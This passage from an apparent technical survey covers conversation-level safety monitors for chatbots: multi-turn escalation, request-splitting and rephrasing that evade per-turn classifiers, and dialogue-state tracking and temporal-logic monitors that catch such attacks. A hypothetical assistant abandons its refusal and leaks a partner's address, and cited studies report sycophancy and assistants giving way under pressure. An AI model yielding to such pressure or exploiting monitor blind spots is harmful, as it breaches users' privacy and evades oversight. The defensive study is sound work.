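# Explicit dialogue state as a basis for conversation-level AI safety monitors

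## How a conversation can become unsafe when each message looks harmless

A safety monitor for a chatbot is a program that runs outside the language model and raises an alarm or blocks a reply when it detects something dangerous in the conversation. Most monitors judge one message or one turn at a time (a turn is a user message and the assistant's reply to it). They miss some harm because it depends on what the user and the assistant said earlier. To catch it, a monitor can reread the whole conversation before every reply, or it can keep a dialogue state, which is a compact record of what matters in the conversation so far, updated each turn. The state is explicit when each part of the record has a stated meaning that a person can read, such as "the assistant has refused". Booking systems that talk to customers, programs that check other programs as they run, and network intrusion detectors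 all kept such records long before chatbot safety monitors did.

### What most monitors look at

A typical monitor is a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one in commercial use. When the classifier detects a restricted biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends it to a less capable model. The classifier can flag harmless text (a false positive) or miss harmful text (a false negative). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and accepted many false positives, then narrowed the classifier and cut these transfers by about 85 percent in its own tests.

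Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecGuard* that most guard models classify single prompts, replies or turns and then combine the local verdicts. One reason is that guard models were first built to catch what *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls direct harm, where a single message realises a harmful intent by itself. A monitor can catch such a message without any context.

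Another reason is that frequent safety checks add computation and delay, as *AERIC* (2026) points out. Training a guard on whole conversations also takes a lot of computation because, according to *Defensive M2S* (2026), developers have to generate each assistant reply in the training data from everything that came before it. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every turn has a similar problem. If each turn adds one unit of text, it processes n(n+1)/2 units over n turns, which is 21 units for six turns and 1,275 for fifty. A monitor that reads only the new turn processes 6 and 50. In practice, storing intermediate computation between turns narrows the difference.

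Developers have begun to build classifiers that read more of the conversation at once. Anthropic's older classifiers checked the input and the output separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with one that reads the reply together with the input that led to it. People hired to attack the system then found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per query. The new classifier needed about 50 percent more compute, but a later redesign reduced its compute use by a factor of over 40. A classifier can still read more text without keeping track of events. Li and colleagues observe that even guard models given the full history return verdicts that don't refer to the order of events across turns.

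A stateful monitor keeps information from one turn to the next, while a stateless monitor does not. For a stateful monitor, most of the design questions are about what information to keep.

### A phone company's assistant

In turn 1 of a hypothetical conversation, a user asks a phone company's customer-service assistant about plans, and the assistant lists them. In turn 2, the user says they are calling for their partner, who holds the account. In turn 3, the user asks which city the account is in, and the assistant replies that it must verify the account holder first. In turn 4, the user asks again without offering verification, and the assistant refuses. In turn 5, the user claims that a colleague has already verified them, and the assistant thanks them for letting it know. In turn 6, the user asks the assistant to continue, and it gives them the partner's address.

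No single turn here is alarming. People do call on behalf of their partners, a request to continue is harmless in itself, and such an assistant may routinely read out addresses to verified customers. Turn 6 is a privacy breach because nobody checked the caller's identity and the assistant dropped its own refusal on the caller's word alone. The breach is serious if the partner has moved out to get away from the caller. A stateless monitor could still prevent it with a rule against all addresses, but that rule would also block every legitimate caller.

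### The gap, stated formally

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure conversational risk accumulation. They write a session (the stretch of interaction over which the monitor keeps one memory, usually one conversation) as S = (t₁, …, tₙ), where each turn tᵢ pairs a user message with a reply. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy. The function g scores the risk of one turn alone, from 0 to 1, and G scores a turn in the light of all the turns before it. Risk accumulates in a session when

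$$y(S)=1,\qquad \max_i g(t_i)<\tau,\qquad \max_i G(t_i\mid S_{1\ldots i-1})\ge\theta,$$

where τ is the alarm threshold for single turns and θ the threshold for the session. Take some invented scores for the phone company, with both thresholds at 0.5. The six turns alone might score 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, so the stateless monitor stays silent throughout. A score that uses the history might reach 0.6 at turn 5 and 0.9 at turn 6.

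The definition is relative to g, so a sharper turn-level classifier shrinks the set of conversations that qualify. Mishra and colleagues require only that some suitable G exists, and a function that outputs 1 for every conversation would satisfy that. The condition is meaningful only if G must also stay below θ on harmless conversations, including those in which a colleague really did verify the caller.

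In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) gave three assistants the same harmful goals both as a single complete request and through a conversation with a simulated user. From the single request to the conversation, the harm score rose from 9.85 to 86.36 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76 to 42.42 percent for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.00 to 14.39 percent for GPT-5-mini. The study included only goals that break naturally into at least three stages, so the difference may be smaller for harmful goals in general. The models are also small by late-2026 standards.

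Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested much longer exchanges. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, and a classifier labelled every message. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100 percent at the first turn to 38–61 percent at the sixth and 15–44 percent at the fifty-first. Meanwhile, the same classifier rated the user's messages as safer over time, so a monitor that read only those messages would have reported less risk as the replies got worse. The test covered only two harmful prompts, and no human checked the labels. It also falls partly outside the formal definition because the classifier flagged the bad replies individually, so a stateless monitor that reads replies could have caught them too. The result is good evidence that assistants give way under pressure, but weaker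 evidence that only a stateful monitor would detect it.

Performance on single requests and performance over conversations can also change differently from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic tests the two separately and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns.

### Escalation, splitting, disclosure and drift

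In gradual escalation, a user presses for something in small steps and the assistant moves from refusal towards compliance. The evidence is the change in the assistant's behaviour, so a monitor has to keep a record of earlier refusals. The phone company's assistant follows this pattern between turns 4 and 6.

A user can also split a request into individually acceptable parts whose answers together amount to something the assistant would have refused. Remembering refusals does not help here because there may be none. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* formalizes the condition as a harmful intent that follows logically from the combined content of several messages. The monitor cannot hold a list of all such intents, because nobody can know them in advance.

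Information about a person or an organisation can build up in much the same way. A city, an employer and a work schedule may each be harmless to reveal, but together they can locate someone. *CAMP* (2026) notes that earlier work on masking personal data turn by turn had not directly studied this build-up within a session. The build-up can also be quick. In 970 runs of conversations between AI agents, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that the share with a leak through the agents' behaviour rose from 2.0 percent at turn 1 to 32.1 percent at turn 20, but 188 of the 311 first leaks came between turns 1 and 3. A monitor that waits for a long trend would miss most of those first leaks.

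Mishra and colleagues describe another case, in which a user inserts misleading, policy-like text that later replies rely on. The claim about the colleague in turn 5 is similar but milder.

A conversation can also drift into harm without an attacker. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Over 80 percent of the assistants' messages showed markers of sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). Chatbot claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues leave open whether such messages prolong conversations or result from their length. In *DelusionEval* (2026), newer chatbots still showed behaviours typical of delusional spirals when tested on transcripts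 from 18 such users.

Checking each message for truth would not be enough to prevent delusional spiraling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. In this model, a sycophantic chatbot restricted to factual statements can still lead the user into a spiral, though less often than an unrestricted one.

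Detecting drift may not always require memory of earlier turns. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had AI models play ordinary users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three open-weight assistants, and tracked the assistants' internal activity. Coding and writing help kept the assistants close to their usual character, whereas therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. But the latest user message alone explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in an assistant's position relative to that character, so a careful stateless monitor might detect much of the drift. A whole conversation also contains more replies than its opening turn, which partly explains why all 15 models compared in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) broke at least one behavioural check in a larger share of conversations than of opening turns.

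### What a monitor could remember

A dialogue state sₜ = f(Hₜ) is a function of the conversation history Hₜ up to turn t. For a running monitor, the useful functions are those it can compute from only the previous state and the new turn, sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, uₜ, rₜ). The history carries information that the last message lacks. When *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) replayed users' last messages without the earlier conversation, the answer changed materially in an estimated 44.7 percent of cases.

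The most readable candidate for f is a set of named facts. After turn 5 of the phone company conversation, the set might contain "the caller is not the account holder", "the assistant refused a request for account data" and "the caller claims verification", with "identity checked" still false. Li and colleagues use 15 yes-or-no facts, called propositions, and write rules about them in temporal logic, a notation for describing the order of events.

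A belief state assigns probabilities to situations that the monitor cannot observe, such as whether a caller is honestly helping someone or is after another person's data. Suppose one caller in a hundred is after someone else's data, and such callers are ten times as likely as honest ones to claim that they were verified earlier. When a caller makes that claim, the probability that they are after someone else's data rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. A list of facts cannot express this doubt, but a belief state needs someone to supply the likelihoods.

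A learned vector is a list of numbers that a neural network updates at each turn. Mishra and colleagues' network keeps 128 numbers, none of which has a stated meaning. Updating them takes little compute, but nobody can tell from them why the alarm went off.

Finally, the state can be the full transcript, in which case f leaves the history unchanged. Guo and colleagues define their monitor's state this way, as all the queries, replies and earlier monitor feedback. This preserves all the information, but the record grows with every turn, and the monitor must work out again each time which parts matter.

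Real systems can fall between named facts and learned vectors. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk and that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. The notes are readable, like named facts, but have no fixed list of entries. In tests across several conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and 52 percent in cases of harm to others, but the company did not publish the baselines. OpenAI also graded the notes for factual accuracy, which nobody can do with a learned vector, and they scored 4.34 out of 5.

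### Tractable, and robust to rephrasing

An explicit state is attractive because a monitor can update it with little computation, an engineer can check the rules that use it, and a reviewer can see why an alarm went off. These advantages matter little if a user can avoid the alarm by choosing other words.

Rephrasing a message changes its wording but not what it asks for or conveys. If H′ is a rephrased version of H, a robust state satisfies f(H′) = f(H), at least in the parts that the rules use. In turn 5 the caller might say that a colleague has verified them, or that they went through all of this with the last person. Both statements should set the same fact, but a search for the word "verified" finds only the first. An explicit state is only as robust as its grounding, the step that turns free text into facts.

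Li and colleagues point out that propositions recording surface cues become unstable when messages are paraphrased. They add that a proposition such as "this conversation is a jailbreak" (a successful attempt to get around the assistant's safeguards) might hold up better, but a classifier has then already made the decision and the rule adds nothing. Useful propositions have to fall between these two extremes. Using a full transcript doesn't avoid the paraphrase problem, because every rewording changes the transcript and the model reading it has to recognise the two versions as equivalent.

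### How researchers score a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that do. Precision is the share of alarms that come from harmful conversations. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. It also depends on the share of test conversations that are harmful. A monitor with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01 has an F1 of about 0.94 when half the conversations are harmful, and about 0.02 when one in ten thousand is.

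AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. When a monitor scores every turn, Mishra and colleagues use the highest score as the session's score.

All these figures depend on what the test counts as harmful. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label any attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only successful ones. If the phone company's assistant had refused again in turn 6, the conversation would be harmful under the first rule and harmless under the second. Unintended patterns in a dataset can also affect the figures. In one version of CoSafe, a public set of attacks on chatbots, the task is to tell gradual attacks from direct ones. Mishra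 and colleagues found that every gradual attack had three user messages and every direct attack had one, so a program that only counts messages separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0.

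## Dialogue state tracking: how task-oriented systems record where a conversation stands

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a user do something specific, such as book a table or find a train. Its dialogue state tracker records what the user wants across several messages. Researchers have built and tested trackers for well over a decade, and their results give a first indication of how reliably software can turn conversation into an explicit state.

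### Slots, values and dialogue acts

A slot is a field that the system may need to fill, such as the type of food, and a value is its content, such as "British". Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, separate the turn-level state Lₜ, which holds what the latest turn added, from the dialogue-level state Bₜ, which holds everything so far. In their example, the user has already asked for a restaurant in the centre, and in turn 2 asks for British food at 18:00. L₂ then has two entries, and B₂ has three:

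$$B_2=\{\text{area}=\text{centre},\ \text{food}=\text{British},\ \text{booking time}=18{:}00\}$$

The tracker computes Bₜ by copying Bₜ₋₁ and overwriting every slot that Lₜ fills. Many trackers also reread earlier messages to interpret the new one.

In the classical design, a language-understanding component translates the user's message into dialogue acts, which describe what the message does, before the tracker runs. In *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Task-Oriented Dialog*, Liu, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) describe an act by its domain, intent, slot names and slot values. A request for a train that reaches Cambridge by 20:45 becomes `train: inform(destination = Cambridge, arrival = 20:45)`. If the user has already mentioned trains, they may just say "to Cambridge, by 20:45", and the component has to infer the domain from context. The tracker then updates the state, and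 a dialogue policy uses the state to choose the next action, such as asking for a missing slot or confirming a booking. Newer systems often combine several of these steps in one language model.

An explicit record also lets a program check each change to it. *SAGE* (2026) evaluates dialogue systems by comparing the slots before and after every turn. It checks, among other things, that the system confirms only when the preconditions hold and that the conversation supports every value written. Fixed rules decide the cases they cover, a small language model judges cases that require reading, and a large model is used only when the first two stages abstain. The phone company could use a similar check to ensure its assistant gives out an address only after "identity checked" becomes true.

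### Tracking with probabilities

Early spoken systems often misheard their users. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review systems that handle such errors with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a model of a system that must act without seeing the true state, which in a booking system is what the user wants. The system keeps a belief b(s), the probability of each possible state s. After it takes action a and observes o, the new belief is

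$$b'(s')=\eta\,P(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s).$$

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief and the transition probabilities. The likelihood P(o | s′, a) then gives more weight to states that make the observation more likely, and η rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Turns 3 to 5 of the phone company conversation can be modeled with two hidden states, "ordinary caller" and "caller after someone else's data". In this example, the second state has a probability of 1 percent at the start, an ordinary caller switches to it with a probability of 1 percent per turn, and nobody switches back. These probabilities and the likelihoods below are invented.

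| Turn | What the caller does | Likelihood if ordinary | Likelihood if after data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Asks which city the account is in | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Asks again without offering verification | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Claims that a colleague has verified them | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In turn 3, the predicted probability that the caller is after someone else's data is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0199. Weighting both states by their likelihoods gives

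$$b_3=\frac{0.60\times0.0199}{0.60\times0.0199+0.30\times0.9801}\approx0.039.$$

Turn 4 starts from this result. The prediction is 0.039 + 0.01 × 0.961 ≈ 0.049, and the new observation raises it to

$$b_4=\frac{0.40\times0.0486}{0.40\times0.0486+0.05\times0.9514}\approx0.290.$$

In turn 5, the prediction is 0.297, and

$$b_5=\frac{0.20\times0.2973}{0.20\times0.2973+0.02\times0.7027}\approx0.809.$$

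By itself, the claim about the colleague would raise a belief of 1 percent to only about 9 percent, but after the two earlier requests it raises the belief to 81 percent. The result depends heavily on the likelihoods. If ordinary callers made the claim 6 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, the final belief would be about 59 percent.

The belief also depends on the caller's wording. Suppose the caller says they went through all of this with the last person, and the language-understanding component treats this as small talk that both kinds of caller are equally likely to make. The belief then stays at 30 percent. The equation handles uncertainty about the caller correctly, but it can't use a claim that the language-understanding component missed.

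With two hidden states, the update takes a few multiplications per turn, however long the conversation gets. Booking systems have far more states. For example, 25 slots with ten possible values each give 10²⁵ combinations, and Young and colleagues note that exact POMDP models are computationally intractable. Many later trackers output one value per slot instead, which takes much less computation but doesn't record how uncertain the tracker is.

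### How accurate trackers are

The Dialog State Tracking Challenges, a series of competitions, let research groups compare trackers on the same data. The fourth had many more possible slot values than earlier editions, and entrants had to interpret the raw text themselves. *Robust Dialog State Tracking for Large Ontologies* (Dernoncourt, Lee and colleagues, 2016) reports that its method came first among seven teams. The method used elaborate string matching and rules for working out what words like "it" refer to.

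Since 2018, the main test has been MultiWOZ, a set of 10,438 conversations between people about restaurants, hotels, trains and other travel needs. Its standard score is joint goal accuracy, which *AVERT* (2026) defines as the fraction of turns in which the predicted state matches the correct one exactly. A single missing or extra value makes the whole turn wrong. If the tracker builds on its own earlier output, the mistake can carry into later turns. A tracker that gets each update right 95 percent of the time and never corrects an error has a correct state in 70 percent of conversations after seven turns and in 8 percent after fifty.

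The best score on MultiWOZ rose from 15.8 percent in 2018 to 55.7 percent in 2020, according to Li, Yavuz and colleagues. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, reached 65.19 percent by training small models to find the relevant slots and having Claude 3.7 Sonnet fill in the values. When Claude did the whole task from a prompt with examples, it scored 38.43 percent. *ReacTOD* (2026) added error checks around language models that had no training examples from the task. With these checks, gpt-oss-20B scored 52.71 percent on MultiWOZ, 14 points above the previous best without such examples, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.68 percent on a different dataset, Schema-Guided Dialogue. Stronger models have since come out, so these figures probably understate what is now possible.

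Scores from different versions of MultiWOZ are hard to compare because later versions corrected many labels. *Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) reports that the tracker D3ST scores 58.6 percent on version 2.0 and 75.9 percent on version 2.4, while GPT-4o scores 64.3 and 83.2 percent. When Li, Yavuz and colleagues had three people check 100 original turns from version 2.1, the majority judged the labelled state correct in only 85. Many apparent tracking errors were therefore labelling errors. A safety dataset could easily have the same problem, since whether an assistant has "refused" is often less clear than whether a user wants British food.

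Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the tracker depends on earlier messages. One of their small models identified the right slots 50 percent of the time from the current message alone, 69 percent with two earlier messages and 72 percent with the full history. Most of the gain came from recent messages, which is encouraging for a monitor that keeps only a short record. However, an attacker might rely on a remark from forty messages ago, which people booking a hotel rarely do.

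Storing the state takes little time, but extracting it from the text can be slow. In the same system, finding the slots took 12 milliseconds per turn, while filling in the values with a language model took 2 to 4 seconds. A safety monitor that uses a large model to extract facts spends a similar amount of time on every turn, even if the rules that use those facts take almost none.

### When users say it differently

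People phrase the same request in many ways, and the survey *Do you follow me?* (2022) lists interpreting these phrasings consistently among the requirements for a tracker. Whether trackers meet this requirement depends heavily on how much the test changes the wording.

Li, Yavuz and colleagues tested the trackers TRADE, SimpleTOD and TripPy. They paraphrased the users' messages by translating them into German and back, which lowered the trackers' joint goal accuracy by at most 2 points. This test was mild because back-translation often changes little, and they kept the original message when no translation preserved the required values.

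The main test, CoCo, changed the user's request by adding, dropping or replacing slots, then generated a new message that fitted the conversation. The TRADE tracker's score fell from 49.4 to 18.6 percent, and TripPy's fell from 61.3 to 35.5 percent. The correct state also changes in this test, so it involves more than rephrasing, but it reveals how much the trackers relied on familiar content. For seven common slots, such as hotel names and train destinations, 94 to 100 percent of the values in the original evaluation data also appeared in the training data. Substituting unfamiliar values lowered the scores considerably, even when the rest of the sentence stayed the same. After training on similar generated conversations, TripPy recovered to 56.2 percent.

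Liu and colleagues paraphrased much more heavily. Their language model wrote each new message from the dialogue act rather than from the original sentence, and about 74 percent of the words changed. Human checkers found that 97 percent of a sample kept the meaning. On these paraphrases, the dialogue-act F1 of a BERT-based language-understanding model fell from 93.4 to 88.5 percent, and adding altered messages to the training data raised it only to 89.5 percent. The same training almost eliminated the drop from hesitations and self-corrections, so paraphrase seems harder to fix with extra examples.

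A loss of five points per turn can become much larger in the accumulated state. In *Know Thy Strengths*, Cho, Sankar and colleagues (2021) gave the same kind of paraphrase to complete trackers. They counted a turn as correct only if the tracker got the state right in both wordings:

$$\text{cJGA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{correct on }H_i\text{ and correct on }H_i'\big],$$

where H′ᵢ is the reworded version of conversation Hᵢ. This is close to the condition f(H′) = f(H) for a robust state, with the added requirement that the state be correct.

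| Tracker | Correct in original wording | Correct in both wordings |
|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 62.3% | 36.2% |
| ConvBERT-DG | 62.0% | 35.9% |
| BART-DST | 52.5% | 43.0% |
| SOLOIST | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| MUPPET-DST | 54.9% | 45.4% |

TripPy and ConvBERT-DG select values from the text or from a fixed list, while the other three trackers write the state out as new text. The first two score highest on the ordinary test, but when the wording changes, they stay correct on only about 58 percent of the turns they had gotten right, compared with 81 to 83 percent for the other three. A developer who chose a tracker by ordinary accuracy would therefore pick one of the two that handle rewording worst. TripPy does better than the other three with unfamiliar names. When the researchers scrambled the letters of place and business names, TripPy was right on both the original and scrambled versions of 16.5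 percent of turns, compared with 8 to 11 percent for the other three.

All five trackers are small and old by current standards, and modern language models very likely handle paraphrase better. The testing method is still useful because a paired score reveals inconsistency that separate accuracy scores for the two wordings can miss. Those separate scores can be similar even if the tracker fails on different conversations each time.

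### Language models as their own trackers

A language model can act directly on the transcript without keeping a separate state. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) examined what eight such models retain internally during booking conversations. Just before a model acted, a simple readout of its internal activity could usually be used to identify which topics and slots were active. The readout recovered the exact value only 18 to 31 percent of the time at that point, compared with 96 to 99 percent when taken where the user had stated the value, three turns earlier. When a user changed a value, the old one still influenced the model's choice. Dokme and Heck then built a controller that uses the readout to correct database queries. It raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8 to 62.1 percent on average over five models. In these cases the information was often still available,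 but the model didn't reliably apply the current version.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to write the state down. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on 240 scripted conversations containing 1,438 assistant turns. The simulated users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, and sometimes digressed before returning to the task. Because the changes were scripted, a program could compute the true state. Varshney and Yadav prompted the model to list the active and withdrawn rules before each answer.

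The model's list matched the true state 0.3 percent of the time. It omitted rules, confused one type with another, invented rules from the content of the task and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. Exact matching is strict, since one wrong word limit counts as much as an empty list. But writing the list also made the model's answers worse. The share of active rules that it followed fell from 79 to 59 percent, and the share of conversations with no violation at any turn fell from 27.5 to 8.8 percent.

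Varshney and Yadav then fine-tuned the model on states and answers that had passed an automatic check. Its states now matched 92 percent of the time on familiar types of rule, but only 51 percent on a test in which six of the eighteen types were new. On that second test, the model also got worse at dropping withdrawn rules, following 25 percent of them, up from 13 percent before fine-tuning. A further round of training, which contrasted answers that followed withdrawn rules with answers that didn't, reduced this to 9 percent but barely changed the accuracy of the states, so the model got better at acting on withdrawals without getting much better at recording them.

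*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) found a similar gap in some other models, which could repeat instructions they no longer followed. Across seven models, the strict score for retaining constraints ranged from 62.4 to 100 percent, so the problem is far from universal. The StateWise result comes from one small model and one prompt, and a current frontier model would probably write a much better list.

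The gap between recording and obeying matters less for a safety monitor, which needs only an accurate record because a separate program can apply the rules to the state. The fall from 92 to 51 percent is more worrying, since monitored conversations will also include kinds of events that are missing from the training data.

### What carries over to safety monitoring

The basic structure carries over well to safety monitors, and developers can reuse the tests too. They can script conversations in which the true state is known, reword every message, and count how often the monitor records the state correctly in both versions. The whole state may not need to be correct. A rule about releasing addresses depends on perhaps three facts, so an error in any other fact doesn't affect it.

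A booking system has a closed list of slots because its designers know what a booking requires. The phone company can likewise name most of the facts relevant to an identity check in advance. Designers of a general-purpose chatbot can't do the same, because nobody can list every harmful request that a user might split up.

Booking systems also benefit from users who want them to succeed. If the system hears "Oxford" instead of "Cambridge", the user will usually notice and correct it. The uncertainty in the early POMDP systems came largely from poor speech recognition, not from deception. A caller trying to get someone else's data has no reason to point out that the monitor missed a claim, and can keep trying new wordings until one of them gets the address.

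The values in a booking conversation are also unusually easy to find. Even the heavy paraphrases by Liu and colleagues left most slot values, such as "Cambridge", unchanged, because a filter restored or rejected messages that had lost a value. A fact such as "the caller claims that someone has already verified them" has no fixed word to look for, so tests on booking data probably underestimate how much rewording can disrupt a safety monitor.

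The update rule also has to change, because a safety monitor must keep a permanent record of certain events and often of their order. A booking tracker overwrites old values because only the user's current wishes matter. If a monitor stored the assistant's latest response to a request for account data in one slot, "complied" would overwrite "refused" in turn 6 and erase the evidence that the assistant had backed down. StateWise keeps withdrawn rules in a separate list for a related reason.

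## Runtime verification: checking a running record against a written rule

Runtime verification is a branch of software engineering in which one program monitors another as it runs and checks its behaviour against a written rule. Many of these rules concern the order of events, such as "send no messages after reading a file". A monitor for such a rule has to keep a permanent record of certain events, which a booking tracker doesn't do. Researchers have known for over twenty years how to generate these monitors automatically from the rule.

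### Judging the run that is happening

In model checking, a program examines every possible execution of a system before anyone uses it. This requires a precise model, and there are often too many states to examine. In testing, engineers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Runtime verification checks only the execution in progress. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, point out that the method therefore works on a black box that nobody has modeled. The mathematical problem is also usually much easier, because the monitor checks whether one sequence of events obeys the rule, not whether every sequence the system could produce does.

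Runtime verification examines single executions, so it can never prove a system correct. Havelund and Roşu (2002) accepted this limit in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, which describes a method they developed for software at NASA. Little is lost by accepting it for a language model, since a proof would need a usable model of everything the language model might write, and nobody has one. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues for runtime verification because a monitor can check a language model's observable behaviour even though its internal reasoning is opaque. The phone company can check each reply before sending it, even though it can't prove that its assistant will never leak an address.

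### Traces and temporal logic

The monitor does not work on the text itself. It works on a trace, which lists the propositions that are true at each turn. Four propositions are enough for the phone company:

- *v*: the assistant verifies the caller's identity
- *d*: the assistant discloses account details
- *r*: the assistant refuses a request for account data
- *c*: the caller claims that someone verified them earlier

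The six-turn conversation then becomes the trace ∅, ∅, ∅, {r}, {c}, {d}, where ∅ marks a turn in which none of the four propositions is true. The trace leaves out nearly everything, including which plans the assistant listed. Even so, four propositions allow 2⁴ = 16 kinds of turn, and the 15 that Li and colleagues use in SpecGuard allow 32,768.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The original operators apply to the conversation from the current turn onward, and past-time versions apply to the conversation up to that turn.

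| Operator | True at turn t when | Conversational reading |
|---|---|---|
| Next, X p | p is true at turn t + 1 | "On the next turn, the assistant gives the address." |
| Eventually, F p | p is true at turn t or a later one | "Sooner or later, the assistant verifies the caller." |
| Always, G p | p is true at turn t and every later one | "From now on, the assistant gives no address." |
| Until, p U q | q is true at some turn k ≥ t, and p at every turn from t to k − 1 | "The assistant withholds the address until it verifies the caller." |
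| Previously, Y p | p was true at turn t − 1 | "The assistant refused on the last turn." |
| Once, O p | p is true at turn t or was true at an earlier one | "The assistant has verified the caller at some point." |
| Since, p S q | q was true at some turn j ≤ t, and p at every turn after j up to t | "The caller has asked about only one account since passing the check." |

LTL normally describes infinite traces, because its first users wanted to check operating systems and other programs that should never stop. LTLf is a version for finite traces, such as conversations. At the last turn, a "next" formula is always false, and an "eventually" formula is true only if its condition has been met by then.

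The choice affects which calls count as violations. Under LTLf, a caller who only asks about plans and hangs up breaks the rule ¬d U v, "no disclosure until verification", because "until" requires that the verification eventually happens. The same caller satisfies the past-time rule "every disclosure has a verification before it".

LTLf suits a finished log. During a live conversation, the monitor has only the turns so far and no way to tell which turn will be the last. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) recommends keeping the infinite semantics for a similar reason: in monitoring, the observation is finite but the behaviour continues beyond it.

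Past-time rules need a convention for the first turn. Havelund and Roşu assume that whatever is true in the first observed state was also true before it, since a monitor may start partway through a program's run. For a conversation with a real first turn, it makes more sense to assume that nothing happened before. A monitor that starts with "not verified" may raise a false alarm about a caller who passed the check in an earlier session, but it won't treat a caller who never passed the check as verified.

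### From a rule to one bit of memory

The phone company's main rule is that the assistant discloses account details only if it has verified the caller's identity. In past-time logic this is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(d \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,v).$$

Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, uses a formula of the same form for computer security, where access to a resource requires earlier authentication. A naive monitor would search the whole trace for a verification whenever the assistant discloses something. It doesn't have to. Write Oₜ for the value of "once v" at turn t. By definition,

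$$O_t = v_1\lor v_2\lor\dots\lor v_{t-1}\lor v_t .$$

Everything before the last term is Oₜ₋₁, so

$$O_t = v_t\lor O_{t-1},\qquad O_0=\text{false},$$

and the monitor raises an alarm when dₜ is true and Oₜ is false. The entire dialogue state is one bit, which changes from 0 to 1 when the assistant verifies the caller and never changes back.

| Turn | Verified (vₜ) | Disclosed (dₜ) | State (Oₜ) | Alarm |
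|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |

If the account holder had come to the phone in turn 5 and passed the check, the state would have become 1 and the same disclosure in turn 6 would have raised no alarm. A stateless monitor would receive the same input at turn 6 in both conversations.

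"Once" includes the current turn, so a caller can give a PIN and receive the address in a single turn, which is usually fine. But a turn contains both a message and a reply, so the trace doesn't record whether the assistant checked the PIN before or after reading out the address. A stricter monitor would compare dₜ with Oₜ₋₁, but it would also flag some legitimate replies.

The rule also has a hole. A caller could pass the check for their own account and then ask about their partner's. Roşu's examples include a rule that closes a similar gap, under which a system takes commands only from a user who has logged in and has not logged out since. If *s* means that the caller switches to another account, the phone company can require (¬s) S v at every disclosure. Havelund and Roşu give a one-step recursion for "since" as well:

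$$S_t = v_t\lor(\lnot s_t\land S_{t-1}).$$

This bit returns to 0 when the caller switches accounts.

A rule that uses "since" can also detect that the assistant backed down from a refusal. The formula (¬v) S r is true if the assistant has refused and has not verified the caller since then. In the phone company conversation, it becomes true in turn 4 and is still true in turn 6, so a disclosure in turn 6 breaks the rule that a refusal stands until the assistant verifies the caller.

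Havelund and Roşu's program performs this translation for any past-time formula. It numbers the formula and all its parts so that every formula has a lower number than its own parts. At each step, the generated monitor works from the highest number down, so it evaluates each part before any formula that contains it. The monitor stores the results in two rows of bits, one for the current step and one for the previous step. After evaluating the whole formula, it reports a violation if the result is false, then copies the current row over the previous one.

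### From a future-time rule to three states

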